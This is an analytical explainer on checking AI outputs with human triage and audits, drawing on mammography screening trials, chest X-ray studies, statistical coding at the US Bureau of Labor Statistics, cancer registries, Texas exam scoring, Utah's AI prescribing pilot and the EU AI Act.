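Planted errors only show how many mistakes reviewers catch. To find out whether a whole triage scheme leaves more errors than the process it replaces, researchers have to run both on similar cases and look for the errors each one left. Breast cancer screening is the strongest test so far. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so triage could save a lot of work, and researchers can count the readings. They can also randomly assign tens of thousands of women to one process or the other.

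Many missed cancers also come to light on their own. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect but that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Not all interval cancers are readers' mistakes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite research that found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in only about 20% to 30% of cases. But two large randomised groups should have similar numbers of cancers that nobody could have seen, so a difference in interval cancers is evidence of a difference in how well the mammograms were read.

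### One reader or two in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The second reader could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region.

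The radiologists saw the risk score of every mammogram in the AI group. If the score was 8 or higher, they read the images first unaided and then again with the suspicious areas marked. The software also flagged the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI did not analyse any images from the control group.

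Lång and colleagues' interim report, on the first 80,000 women, shows how strongly the score concentrated the cancers:

| Risk score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers detected | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The mammograms with a score of 10 made up 7% of the total but contained 85% of the detected cancers.

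### Non-inferiority as a test of "no loss of quality"

A *non-inferiority* trial can test whether triage is as good as full human review, within a stated tolerance. Researchers decide in advance how much worse triage could be and still be acceptable. Triage passes only if the confidence interval for the difference rules out anything worse than that margin. Finding no significant difference between the two processes is not enough to show that they are equally good, because a small trial may miss even a large difference.

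MASAI's margin allowed 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 extra per 100,000 women at the control group's rate. Lång and colleagues chose this margin by weighing interval cancers against reading work. For the interim analysis, they used a fixed limit instead, and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5.

The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection and workload figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

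| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more), but the difference was not statistically significant. The scheme passed the test because the interval's upper limit of 18% was below the 20% margin, though it would have failed with a 10% margin.

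The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. With so few cancers, equal numbers in the two groups would not have been enough to pass. If there had been 88 in each, the confidence interval would have run from about 26% fewer interval cancers with AI to 34% more. A trial would need roughly 270,000 women per group for a scheme exactly as good as double reading to have an 80% chance of passing.

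The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it partly reflects the larger total number of cancers found in the AI group. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light during the follow-up period without AI. Some may be cancers that the AI helped to find years early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. If the AI group had had the same total number of cancers as the control group, its 82 interval cancers would imply a sensitivity of about 77%.

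Overdiagnosis is a particular concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Screening detected 68 of these in the AI group and 45 in the control group. About half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, and none was in the lowest grade. Hernström and colleagues present this as evidence that the extra detections were clinically relevant.

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, nearly the same as the 44.3% in the interim report. These counts include consensus meetings, where radiologists discuss difficult cases. Nobody timed the work, but Lång and colleagues estimated from the interim data that the reduction would save 4.6 months of one radiologist's time, assuming 50 readings an hour.

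### Routing and reading aids tested together

MASAI tested the routing together with marks, visible scores and an instruction to recall the riskiest 1%, so its results can't isolate the effect of routing. Removing the second reader from most mammograms would normally reduce detection. An earlier analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. MASAI's AI group still had 1.4 more cancers detected per 1,000 women than the control group, probably because the other changes more than made up for the missing second readers.

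AI support may also raise cancer detection without any change in routing. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists in the AI-STREAM study found 13.8% more cancers with AI support than without it, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to make use of the prevalence effect. They expected fewer false alarms at low scores and fewer missed cancers at high ones. The false-positive rate was about the same in both groups, but the trial had no group of radiologists who worked without seeing the scores.

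A trial with four groups could separate the effects of routing and reading aids by testing triage and double reading for everyone, each with and without the aids. It might show that double reading with AI marks finds more cancers than triage with AI marks. MASAI could not show such a loss from triage because it compared triage with unaided double reading.

MASAI also had no auto-accept tier, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. By a rough estimate from the interim figures, leaving mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have removed about two-thirds of the AI group's remaining readings and missed 6 of its 244 detected cancers. The true number of missed cancers could be higher, since radiologists who knew the score was low may have overlooked some that a reader unaware of the score would have seen.

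### Mammograms with no human reader

The German PRAIM study simulated an auto-accept tier on a much larger scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI system tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged any of the most suspicious 1.5% to be unsuspicious, the software showed a "safety net" alert requesting a second look.

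PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to mammograms that, given their tag and pair of readers, were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before the correction, the AI group had a higher recall rate than the control group (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000 women). Afterwards, its rate was slightly lower (37.4 versus 38.3).

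After the correction, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). This met the study's margin, which allowed the detection rate to be up to 10% lower with AI.

Radiologists read every mammogram in the study. Eisemann and colleagues then calculated the results of leaving the normal-tagged ones unread. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The gain came from other parts of the system, including the safety net, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Leaving the normal-tagged mammograms unread would have lost 20 diagnoses. For a team that already has the safety net, the relevant comparison is between the scheme with and without the unread tier. Adding that tier loses about 1.2% of detected cancers.

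Finding those 20 cancers took about 170 hours of reading per cancer, given two readers for each of the AI group's 154,891 normal-tagged mammograms and an average of 39 seconds per reading. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women from this tier, about 95 for every cancer found. Reading the tier makes sense only if finding one of these cancers at screening justifies that much time and that many false alarms.

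Here too, the number of readings avoided overstates the time saved. Mammograms without the normal tag took longer to read, averaging 67 seconds, so leaving 56.7% of mammograms unread would save about 43% of the reading time. MASAI mostly removed second readings of low-risk mammograms, so it probably also saved less than 44% of reading time.

A Spanish study called AITIC, published in March 2026, tested a similar scheme prospectively. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the study included 31,301 women and used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Each mammogram went through both standard double reading and an AI strategy. Under the AI strategy, mammograms the software rated low-risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

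The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammograms, but neither changed significantly with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

The strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. The counts differ by 43, but the detection rates imply a difference of only about 30, so the counts may use different definitions. Of the 11 cancers that the AI strategy missed, 10 had each been noticed by only one of the two readers in the standard process, which suggests that they were hard to see. Transpara is not currently approved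 for use without a human reader in the US or Europe.

Neither PRAIM's nor AITIC's published results include interval cancers, so both count only misses that some reader or the AI noticed at the time. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of stored images that deliberately included extra cancers, shows how many cancers such a count can omit. The AI gave scores of 1 to 7 to only 26 of the 949 cancers detected at screening, but to 109 of the 305 interval cancers. The Norwegian radiologists had not detected those 109 either, so leaving the images unread would not have added to the interval cancers. A low score means that a reader is unlikely to find a cancer, but the woman may still have one.

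### Chest X-rays that AI reports as normal

Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong, and companies sell AI systems that can report some of these without a radiologist, but laws limit their use. In the UK, a person must sign every report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands found that ChestLink could report 15% to 20% of the hospital's chest X-rays as normal, according to *Transforming radiology workflows*, a case study by Oxipit, which makes the system. The hospital has not let ChestLink do this alone, because Dutch law requires a doctor to confirm the result. Most of the evidence therefore comes from stored images or from silent trials, in which the AI analyses new images but doctors don't see the results.

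*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long silent trial at five NHS hospital sites. The AI classed 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the radiologists' reports disagreed and identified 31 clinically significant misses. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays, but the rate was 0.25% among those the AI classed as normal, which would have gone without a radiologist's report. The true rate may be higher, because the review could not find anything that both the AI and the radiologist had missed.

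In a Danish study with a better reference, two chest radiologists labelled 1,961 X-rays without seeing the AI's output, and the researchers compared both the AI and the original hospital reports with those labels. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) gives results for several thresholds. At the loosest threshold, the AI flagged 98% of abnormal images and could have reported about 21% of all X-rays as normal, but roughly 6% of the X-rays reported as normal would have been abnormal. At the strictest, it flagged 99.9% of abnormal images and could have reported about 9% of all X-rays as normal, with perhaps one abnormal image among them.

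The hospital reports had missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal images, far more than the AI did at any of these thresholds. But when the researchers loosened the threshold until the AI missed as many images as the reports, the AI's mistakes were more serious on average. The lead author, Louis Plesner, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. An AI that matches the human miss rate could therefore still lower the quality of care.

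Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of this kind. The table uses their counts for six of them.

| Setting | X-rays | Share called normal | Abnormal images called normal | As a share of "normal" calls | As a share of abnormal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Korean health screening | 5,887 | 42.9% | 18 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
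| Moscow health screening | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Visa screening in the UAE | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Indian healthcare sites | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 0.10% | 33.3% |

The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) gives 28% as the share of images removed from reading in the Danish study, but that figure is the share of normal images removed, not of all images.

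The last two columns can give opposite impressions of the same system. In the Indian study, only one "normal" call in 1,000 was wrong, yet the AI missed a third of the abnormal images. Only 0.3% of the images were abnormal, so a program that called every image normal would have been wrong three times in 1,000. In the Danish hospitals, where most images were abnormal, the AI missed fewer than 1% of them, but one "normal" call in 13 was wrong. A low selective risk (the share of "normal" calls that are wrong) is therefore weak evidence that a system works well when few images are abnormal.

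The Moscow study reported the best results on both measures, but there is reason to doubt them. It counted none of the 260,058 images that the AI passed to radiologists as a false alarm, which would mean that 45% of people at preventive check-ups had an abnormal X-ray. Vasilev and colleagues themselves put the usual share at 1% to 20%. The study may have treated every image that went to a radiologist as correctly sorted. The review, written partly by researchers who ran the Moscow study, concludes that these systems are ready for clinical use. That seems premature, because only two of the 11 studies tested the AI prospectively on a stream of new images.

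Studies also differ in whether they count harmless or long-standing changes as "normal", which affects both the share of X-rays removed from reading and the number of misses. Nash and colleagues call for an agreed definition before hospitals use such systems.

### What carries over to other AI outputs

Organisations that check text, codes or extracted data can use the same trial design. They can randomly assign outputs to full review or triage, set a margin in advance, and measure both the work and the remaining errors. Their trials can be much smaller, because errors are usually more common than interval cancers. Suppose full review leaves 5% of outputs wrong and the margin allows triage to leave up to 20% more errors, which is 6% of outputs. If the two methods are equally good, about 9,000 outputs per group would give an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority.

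The hard part is finding the errors. A missed cancer often causes symptoms that lead to a diagnosis, but people may never notice a wrong occupation code. In the example, someone would have to check all 18,000 final outputs independently, without knowing which group each came from.

MASAI's 44% reduction in readings doesn't apply to most other work, because it depends on starting with two readers. The AI group averaged 1.15 readings per woman, so a programme with one reader per mammogram would have about 15% more readings if it adopted MASAI's routing. Most organisations that review AI outputs have at most one reviewer per output, so they need to know what happens when they go from one check to none. The evidence on that comes from PRAIM's calculation, AITIC and the chest X-ray studies, all of which are weaker than a randomised trial.

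Screening also has a safeguard that text review usually lacks. A woman whom radiologists recall by mistake has more tests, which normally show that she doesn't have cancer. When a reviewer wrongly changes a correct label or sentence, the mistake usually goes into the final product. Screening is also simpler to score because there is only one disease to predict. A clinical note or data extraction can be wrong in many ways, and one score may predict some errors much better than others.

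Even within mammography, a threshold that suits one software version or setting doesn't always suit another. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that when researchers in Norway compared two versions of Transpara, the newer one gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and the older one to 87.1%. A rule that assigns two readers to mammograms with a score of 10 would therefore send different mammograms to a second reader after an update. Google's mammography system needed a new threshold when researchers moved from stored images to a live test at 12 NHS sites, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. MASAI avoided the problem of updates by using one version of the software throughout, which is harder for organisations that rely on language models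 whose providers replace them every few months.

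## Systems in use and audits of outputs nobody reviewed

An organisation that uses triage in its daily work has no answer key. It sees only the errors its reviewers correct, all of which come from the outputs it sends them. Suppose that nobody checks the low-risk tier in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs. If a model update raised that tier's errors from 60 to 300, reviewers would make the same number of corrections as before, while the residual error rose by 2.4 percentage points. The organisation can detect such a rise directly by checking a random sample of outputs from that tier.

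### How large an audit sample has to be

A clean audit puts an upper limit on a tier's error rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the *rule of three*: when n checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of outputs are wrong therefore takes about 3,000 checks with no errors found.

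The rule assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only a fraction c of errors, they see errors at a rate of p × c, and the limit becomes 3/(n × c).

| Clean checks | Error rate is below, perfect auditors | Error rate is below, 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.85% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.43% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.14% |

Auditors who catch 70% of errors need to check about 4,300 outputs without finding any to bound the error rate below 0.1%. When they do find errors, their raw count understates the rate because they miss the other 30%. If they report 14 errors in a sample of 1,000, the best estimate of the error rate is 2.0%, rather than 1.4%.

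False alarms push the other way. If auditors wrongly mark a share f of the correct outputs as errors, the rate they report is, on average,

p × c + (1 − p) × f

If 0.1% of outputs are wrong, and auditors catch 70% of those errors but also flag 0.5% of correct outputs, they would report an error rate of 0.57%, nearly six times the true rate. In a very accurate tier, most reported errors may be false alarms, so a second person should confirm each one before it is counted. This takes little time because there are few reports to confirm, but it can't find errors the first auditor missed.

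Audits take up a much smaller share of the work saved in large operations than in small ones. A company that auto-accepts 10 million outputs needs the same 3,000 checks as one that auto-accepts 100,000. A team with only 6,000 auto-accepted outputs would have to check about 2,400 of them to rule out six or more errors, which is 40% of the checking it had saved.

A team can get more from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as just inside the threshold. It then has to weight the results. If auditors check 10% of the outputs near the threshold and 1% of the rest, each error they find near the threshold stands for 10 errors and each one elsewhere stands for 100.

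### Measuring what auditors miss

Planted errors can measure an auditor's catch rate, as they did in the experiments on reviewers. Airports similarly use software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If auditors catch 35 out of 50, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. An audit that reports 1.4% errors would then mean a true error rate between 1.7% and 2.5%, before allowing for chance in the audit sample itself. The measured catch rate could also be too high because of the prevalence effect. Real mistakes from earlier audits make better test items than invented ones because they are about as hard to spot as the model's other errors. The team must also remove every planted error before release.

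A second method, which needs no planted errors, is to have two auditors check the same sample independently. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first auditor caught 10 of the 15 errors the second found, so the first auditor's 20 errors are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the auditors found 25, which leaves about 5 that both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. For AI outputs, the estimate is usually too low because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

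### Acceptance sampling in factories

Factories faced the same problem long before AI. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed *acceptance sampling* at Bell Telephone Laboratories starting in the 1920s. In one common version, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough defects. Otherwise, the inspector checks the whole batch and replaces every defective item.

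The share of defective items after this process is the *average outgoing quality*. If a single defect in the sample is enough to trigger a full check, it is

p × (1 − p)ⁿ × (N − n) / N

where N is the batch size, n the sample size and p the share of defective items beforehand. The next table applies this to batches of 1,000 AI outputs with samples of 60.

| Error rate before checking | Average checks per batch, perfect reviewers | Errors left, perfect reviewers | Errors left, 70% catch rate |
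|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 304 | 0.35% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 486 | 0.51% | 0.73% |
| 2% | 720 | 0.56% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 957 | 0.22% | 1.9% |

With perfect reviewers, the average error rate after checking never exceeds about 0.57%, however bad the model becomes, because more batches fail and people check more outputs as the model gets worse. This suits a team whose model may change without warning. But the limit no longer holds if reviewers miss 30% of errors, because that share remains even after a full check. The method also requires a lot of checking when errors are fairly common. People check 72% of the outputs at an error rate of 2%, where a team would do better with a quality signal or a larger tolerance.

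### The elusion test in legal review

In large lawsuits, each side must hand over the relevant documents from collections that may contain millions. Software ranks the documents, and lawyers read only part of the way down the ranking. An *elusion test* draws a random sample from the unread documents and counts how many are relevant. An auto-accept tier is audited the same way, but in an elusion test the errors are relevant documents that the review missed.

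Suppose the discard pile holds 100,000 documents, and a sample of 1,500 contains 3 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 0.2%, which implies about 200 missed documents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many the lawyers found. If they found 800, they have 80% of the relevant documents, but if they found 200, they have only half. The estimate of 200 is also uncertain. At 95% confidence, the pile could contain as many as about 520 relevant documents, in which case finding 800 would amount to only 61%.

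A cancer registry that filters reports takes the same risk. The Kentucky Cancer Registry uses a classifier called OncoID to find pathology reports that mention a cancer it has to record. OncoID's performance can vary between registries because their reports differ in style and source, so staff trained a new version on Kentucky's reports. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) describes how a registry can test such a classifier under realistic conditions and choose a threshold that keeps the review load manageable without losing cases. As with the chest X-rays, the relevant measure is the share of all reportable cases that the registry finds, not the error rate among the discarded reports.

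### When the model or the data change

An audit describes the outputs it sampled, and a change in the model or the data can make it obsolete. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a revised classification of injuries in its injury survey for 2023. Software assigned 95% of the codes for the nature of the injury in 2022 but only 72% in 2023, and its share of the other injury codes fell too. The revision probably caused the fall, because software's share of occupation codes, which have a separate classification, rose from 83% to 89%.

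Here the change shifted work back to people, which served as a warning, but there is no such warning when a model stays confident on unfamiliar data. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure advises moving slowly, holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the software.

A team that replaces a model needs to set a new threshold, as the two versions of Transpara showed. The team can compare the old and new models with little checking by running both on the same inputs. Where the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect which one makes fewer errors. If they give the same answer for 97% of 10,000 inputs, experts need to check only the other 300. Those checks show which model is better but not how many errors either one makes, so the team still needs a fresh audit of the new auto-accept tier.

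### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot will last a year. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new AI pilots in the state, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

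*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review in the acne pilot. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, the physician checks a weekly sample. The next table shows what finding no errors would establish, assuming one prescription per patient and, in the last stage, a random sample of 20 a week.

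| Clean results so far | Error rate is below, perfect physicians | Error rate is below, 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| First 500 patients | 0.60% | 0.85% |
| One weekly sample of 20, taken alone | 14% | 20% |
| Ten weekly samples, taken alone | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The first stage does more to protect patients than to show how reliable the system is. After 100 approvals with no mistakes found, up to 3% of prescriptions could still be wrong, and from then on a mistake can reach a patient before a physician sees it. The second stage gives much better evidence, but mainly about fairly common mistakes. If one patient in 1,000 received a dangerous prescription, the first 500 patients would still have a 61% chance of including no such case. Limiting the system to a few topical drugs is therefore important because it limits the harm from mistakes too rare for the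 reviews to find.

These limits also depend on how carefully physicians read prescriptions that are nearly always acceptable. If they noticed mistakes as rarely as the testers who approved Claude Code's commands, 500 clean results would show only that the error rate was below about 4.4%.

The weekly sample is mostly for detecting changes, and a small sample detects them slowly. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and its error rate rises to 2%. A physician who checks 20 of them with a 70% catch rate has about a 25% chance of finding an error each week. Finding the first one would take four weeks on average, and by then about 80 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Using the samples to show an error rate below 0.1% would take another 2,500 clean checks after the second stage. At 20 a week, that would take more than two years, which is longer than the pilot.

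The level of review in this scheme depends on how many patients the system has treated, not on a quality signal for each prescription. That suits the weekly audit, which needs a random sample. But the same physicians would probably find more mistakes if they also checked the prescriptions that looked most doubtful, such as those for patients who gave unusual answers or take several other medicines. The pilot also has no comparison group of patients treated by doctors in the usual way, so its results could show that errors stay below a fixed limit but not that the AI prescribes as well as a doctor.

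### Injury and expenditure codes in US statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used software to code injury reports since 2014. The quality signal is the probability the software assigns to its top-ranked code, and staff choose the threshold by comparing results with expert codes. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the bureau built that comparison. Three experts in different regions coded each of 1,000 cases without seeing the original codes, and experts in the national office settled their disagreements.

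This gave an error rate for people as well as software. The manual process in the table includes automated consistency checks and later review by state and national staff.

| Code | Manual process correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% |

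Across these codes and one other, the network made 39% fewer errors on average than people did. It coded every case in this test, including those a threshold would have sent to staff, so a combined process could make even fewer errors. But 30% of the network's event codes were wrong, so on its own it would exceed most fixed error limits.

For 2023, the software assigned between 72% and 89% of the codes, depending on the type. These percentages don't measure how many codes went unreviewed. *NLP in Practice*, a set of slides by Boon, Tomson and colleagues (April 2024), lists staff review of every prediction as a safeguard. For those codes, staff therefore check a suggestion instead of coding from scratch, and the evidence doesn't show what would happen without that review.

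A newer system at the bureau comes closer to auto-acceptance. It codes the purchases that households write in expenditure diaries, about 30,000 records a month. Text matching codes about half of them, and a statistical model predicts codes for others. An estimated 10% to 20% of the model's predictions have low confidence and go to people. Before the system was introduced, keying and coding one month of diaries took eight weeks, and 11.8% of the codes were wrong. Boon and colleagues report that accuracy stayed the same with the software and processing time fell by an estimated 73%.

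Pollock, an economist at the bureau, reports that turning the diaries into data became more than 70% faster but only 13% cheaper. This may be partly because people still had to key in the entries. An organisation that wants to know what triage saves should therefore measure staff costs across the whole process, not just the step the software took over.

### Pathology reports in cancer registries

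US cancer registries read pathology reports to record each tumour's site, subsite, histology (tissue type), side of the body and behaviour. The software they use can abstain from making a prediction. The entry *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project* in the US health department's list of AI uses describes the output as a predicted class with a confidence score that staff can use to adjust accuracy.

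The National Cancer Institute's registry programme requires more than 97% accuracy before it will use such a system, according to *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained and tested a neural network on 1.04 million human-coded reports, then tuned it to reach 97% accuracy on the reports it did not abstain on.

| Information coded | Accuracy when coding every report | Share of reports coded at 97% accuracy |
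|---|---|---|
| Site | 91.8% | 82.5% |
| Subsite | 68.7% | 28.0% |
| Histology | 78.6% | 21.5% |
| Side of the body | 91.7% | 78.5% |
| Behaviour | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| All five | 52.2% | 12.7% |

For a registry that wants to skip a report completely, the relevant figure is the share for all five fields. The hardest field largely determines that share, so adding one difficult field to a form can remove most of the benefit of automating the others. A registry could instead accept the fields the model is sure of and have people fill in the rest, but someone would still have to open most reports.

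The network also did worse than its 97% average on some types of cancer. It never assigned the code for mixed ductal and lobular breast carcinoma. It left 94.1% of those reports to people and gave the other 5.9% a different histology code, all of which counted as errors. Some of these errors may come from the reference codes. Dhaubhadel and colleagues show a report that describes only ductal carcinoma, although the registry had coded the cancer as mixed, possibly because its staff had seen other documents. An audit sample for a registry should therefore include any other documents the coders can see.

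The registries use a different model, and it does somewhat better. According to National Cancer Institute slides, it codes 23% to 27% of pathology reports automatically, with more than 98% accuracy across all the data items. Nineteen registries use it, and it saves about 14,000 hours a year, or about 740 hours per registry, which is less than half of one full-time job. Registries had hoped to automate more. *Why I'm not Answering* (2020) gives their goal as at least 95% accuracy, with the model abstaining on no more than half of the reports.

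An error rate below 2% is low, but it measures how often the software disagrees with the registries' own codes. Judging whether the software is as accurate as the registrars would also require knowing how often two registrars disagree.

### Written exam answers in Texas

The Texas state exams (STAAR) include short written answers and essays. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers from the reading and language arts tests. A scoring engine marked all of them, and a separate model estimated how likely each score was to match a human one. Answers in the lowest 10% by this estimate went to human scorers, as did some with unusual features. Because the agency retrained the engine during the test period and both versions flagged answers, the low-confidence group grew to about 16%.

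People also scored a random sample of about 10%, more than 900,000 answers, without seeing the engine's score. This is an audit of the kind described above, on a scale few organisations could afford. In all, people scored 28% of the answers and the engine alone scored the other 72%. Where there was a human score, it always replaced the engine's.

| Short answers | Two people agreed | Engine agreed with the human score |
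|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The confidence signal picked out answers that the engine scored badly. People also found these harder to score, but the engine's agreement fell much further, so it made sense to send them to people. Based on these figures, the engine's score would match a human one for roughly 90% of the remaining short answers. The random-sample comparison slightly favours the engine, because some of the human scores it was compared with came from an expert who had settled a disagreement, while the other column compares two first readings.

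The results are less clear for essays. On a six-point scale for ideas, the engine matched the human score exactly for 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade, and came within one point for 87% to 93%. The agency has no comparable figure for how often two independent pairs of people agree. On the underlying three-point scale, individual human scorers agreed with each other about as often as the engine's models agreed with them.

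One point often makes no difference to a student's result, but it can decide the result near a boundary between performance levels. Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one raw point of the next level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events*. The state now triages essays by the harm an error could do, as well as by confidence. The rule covers students just below a boundary, who could gain from a second look, but not those whom a mistake may have lifted just above it.

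A threshold at the lowest 10% fixes the amount of human work but not the quality of the scores. If the engine became worse at every kind of answer, the same share would go to people, and only the random sample would reveal the problem. That sample excludes the roughly 320,000 essays, about 10% of the total, that simple rules scored as zero. Most of these had fewer than nine words or copied at least 80% of their text from the exam. The rules are probably right nearly all the time, but the audit can't confirm it because no human scored those essays.

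Two news reports imply that Texas cut its scoring staff by around two-thirds, though they disagree on the numbers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle describes a fall of almost 10,000 from about 15,000, and a net saving of about $9.8 million.

### What operators' own figures leave out

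Nearly all of these results come from the organisations that run the systems or helped build them. An agency that tried triage and gave it up has little reason to publish its results, so systems with public figures are probably better than average. Operators also choose what to report. The National Cancer Institute's slides give hours saved but no human error rate, and the bureau's slides don't give the share of the software's coding errors that reviewing staff catch. Even Texas, which publishes far more than the others, reports how often people and the engine agree but not how often either is right.

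An outsider could learn much more from a few additional details: the size and results of the random audit, the number of planted errors and how many of them reviewers caught, and the dates when the model or threshold changed. None of these would reveal a student's essay or a patient's record.

### Legal limits on auto-acceptance

Coding an injury report for national statistics has no direct effect on the injured worker. The law is stricter when an output decides something about a particular person.

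The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for marking exams, selecting job applicants and judging creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as exam marking.

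The AI Act does not generally require a person to check each output, so it leaves room for an auto-accept tier that people monitor and can shut down. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is an exception. Apart from some uses in policing and border control, two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, which in effect sets the verification rate at 100%.

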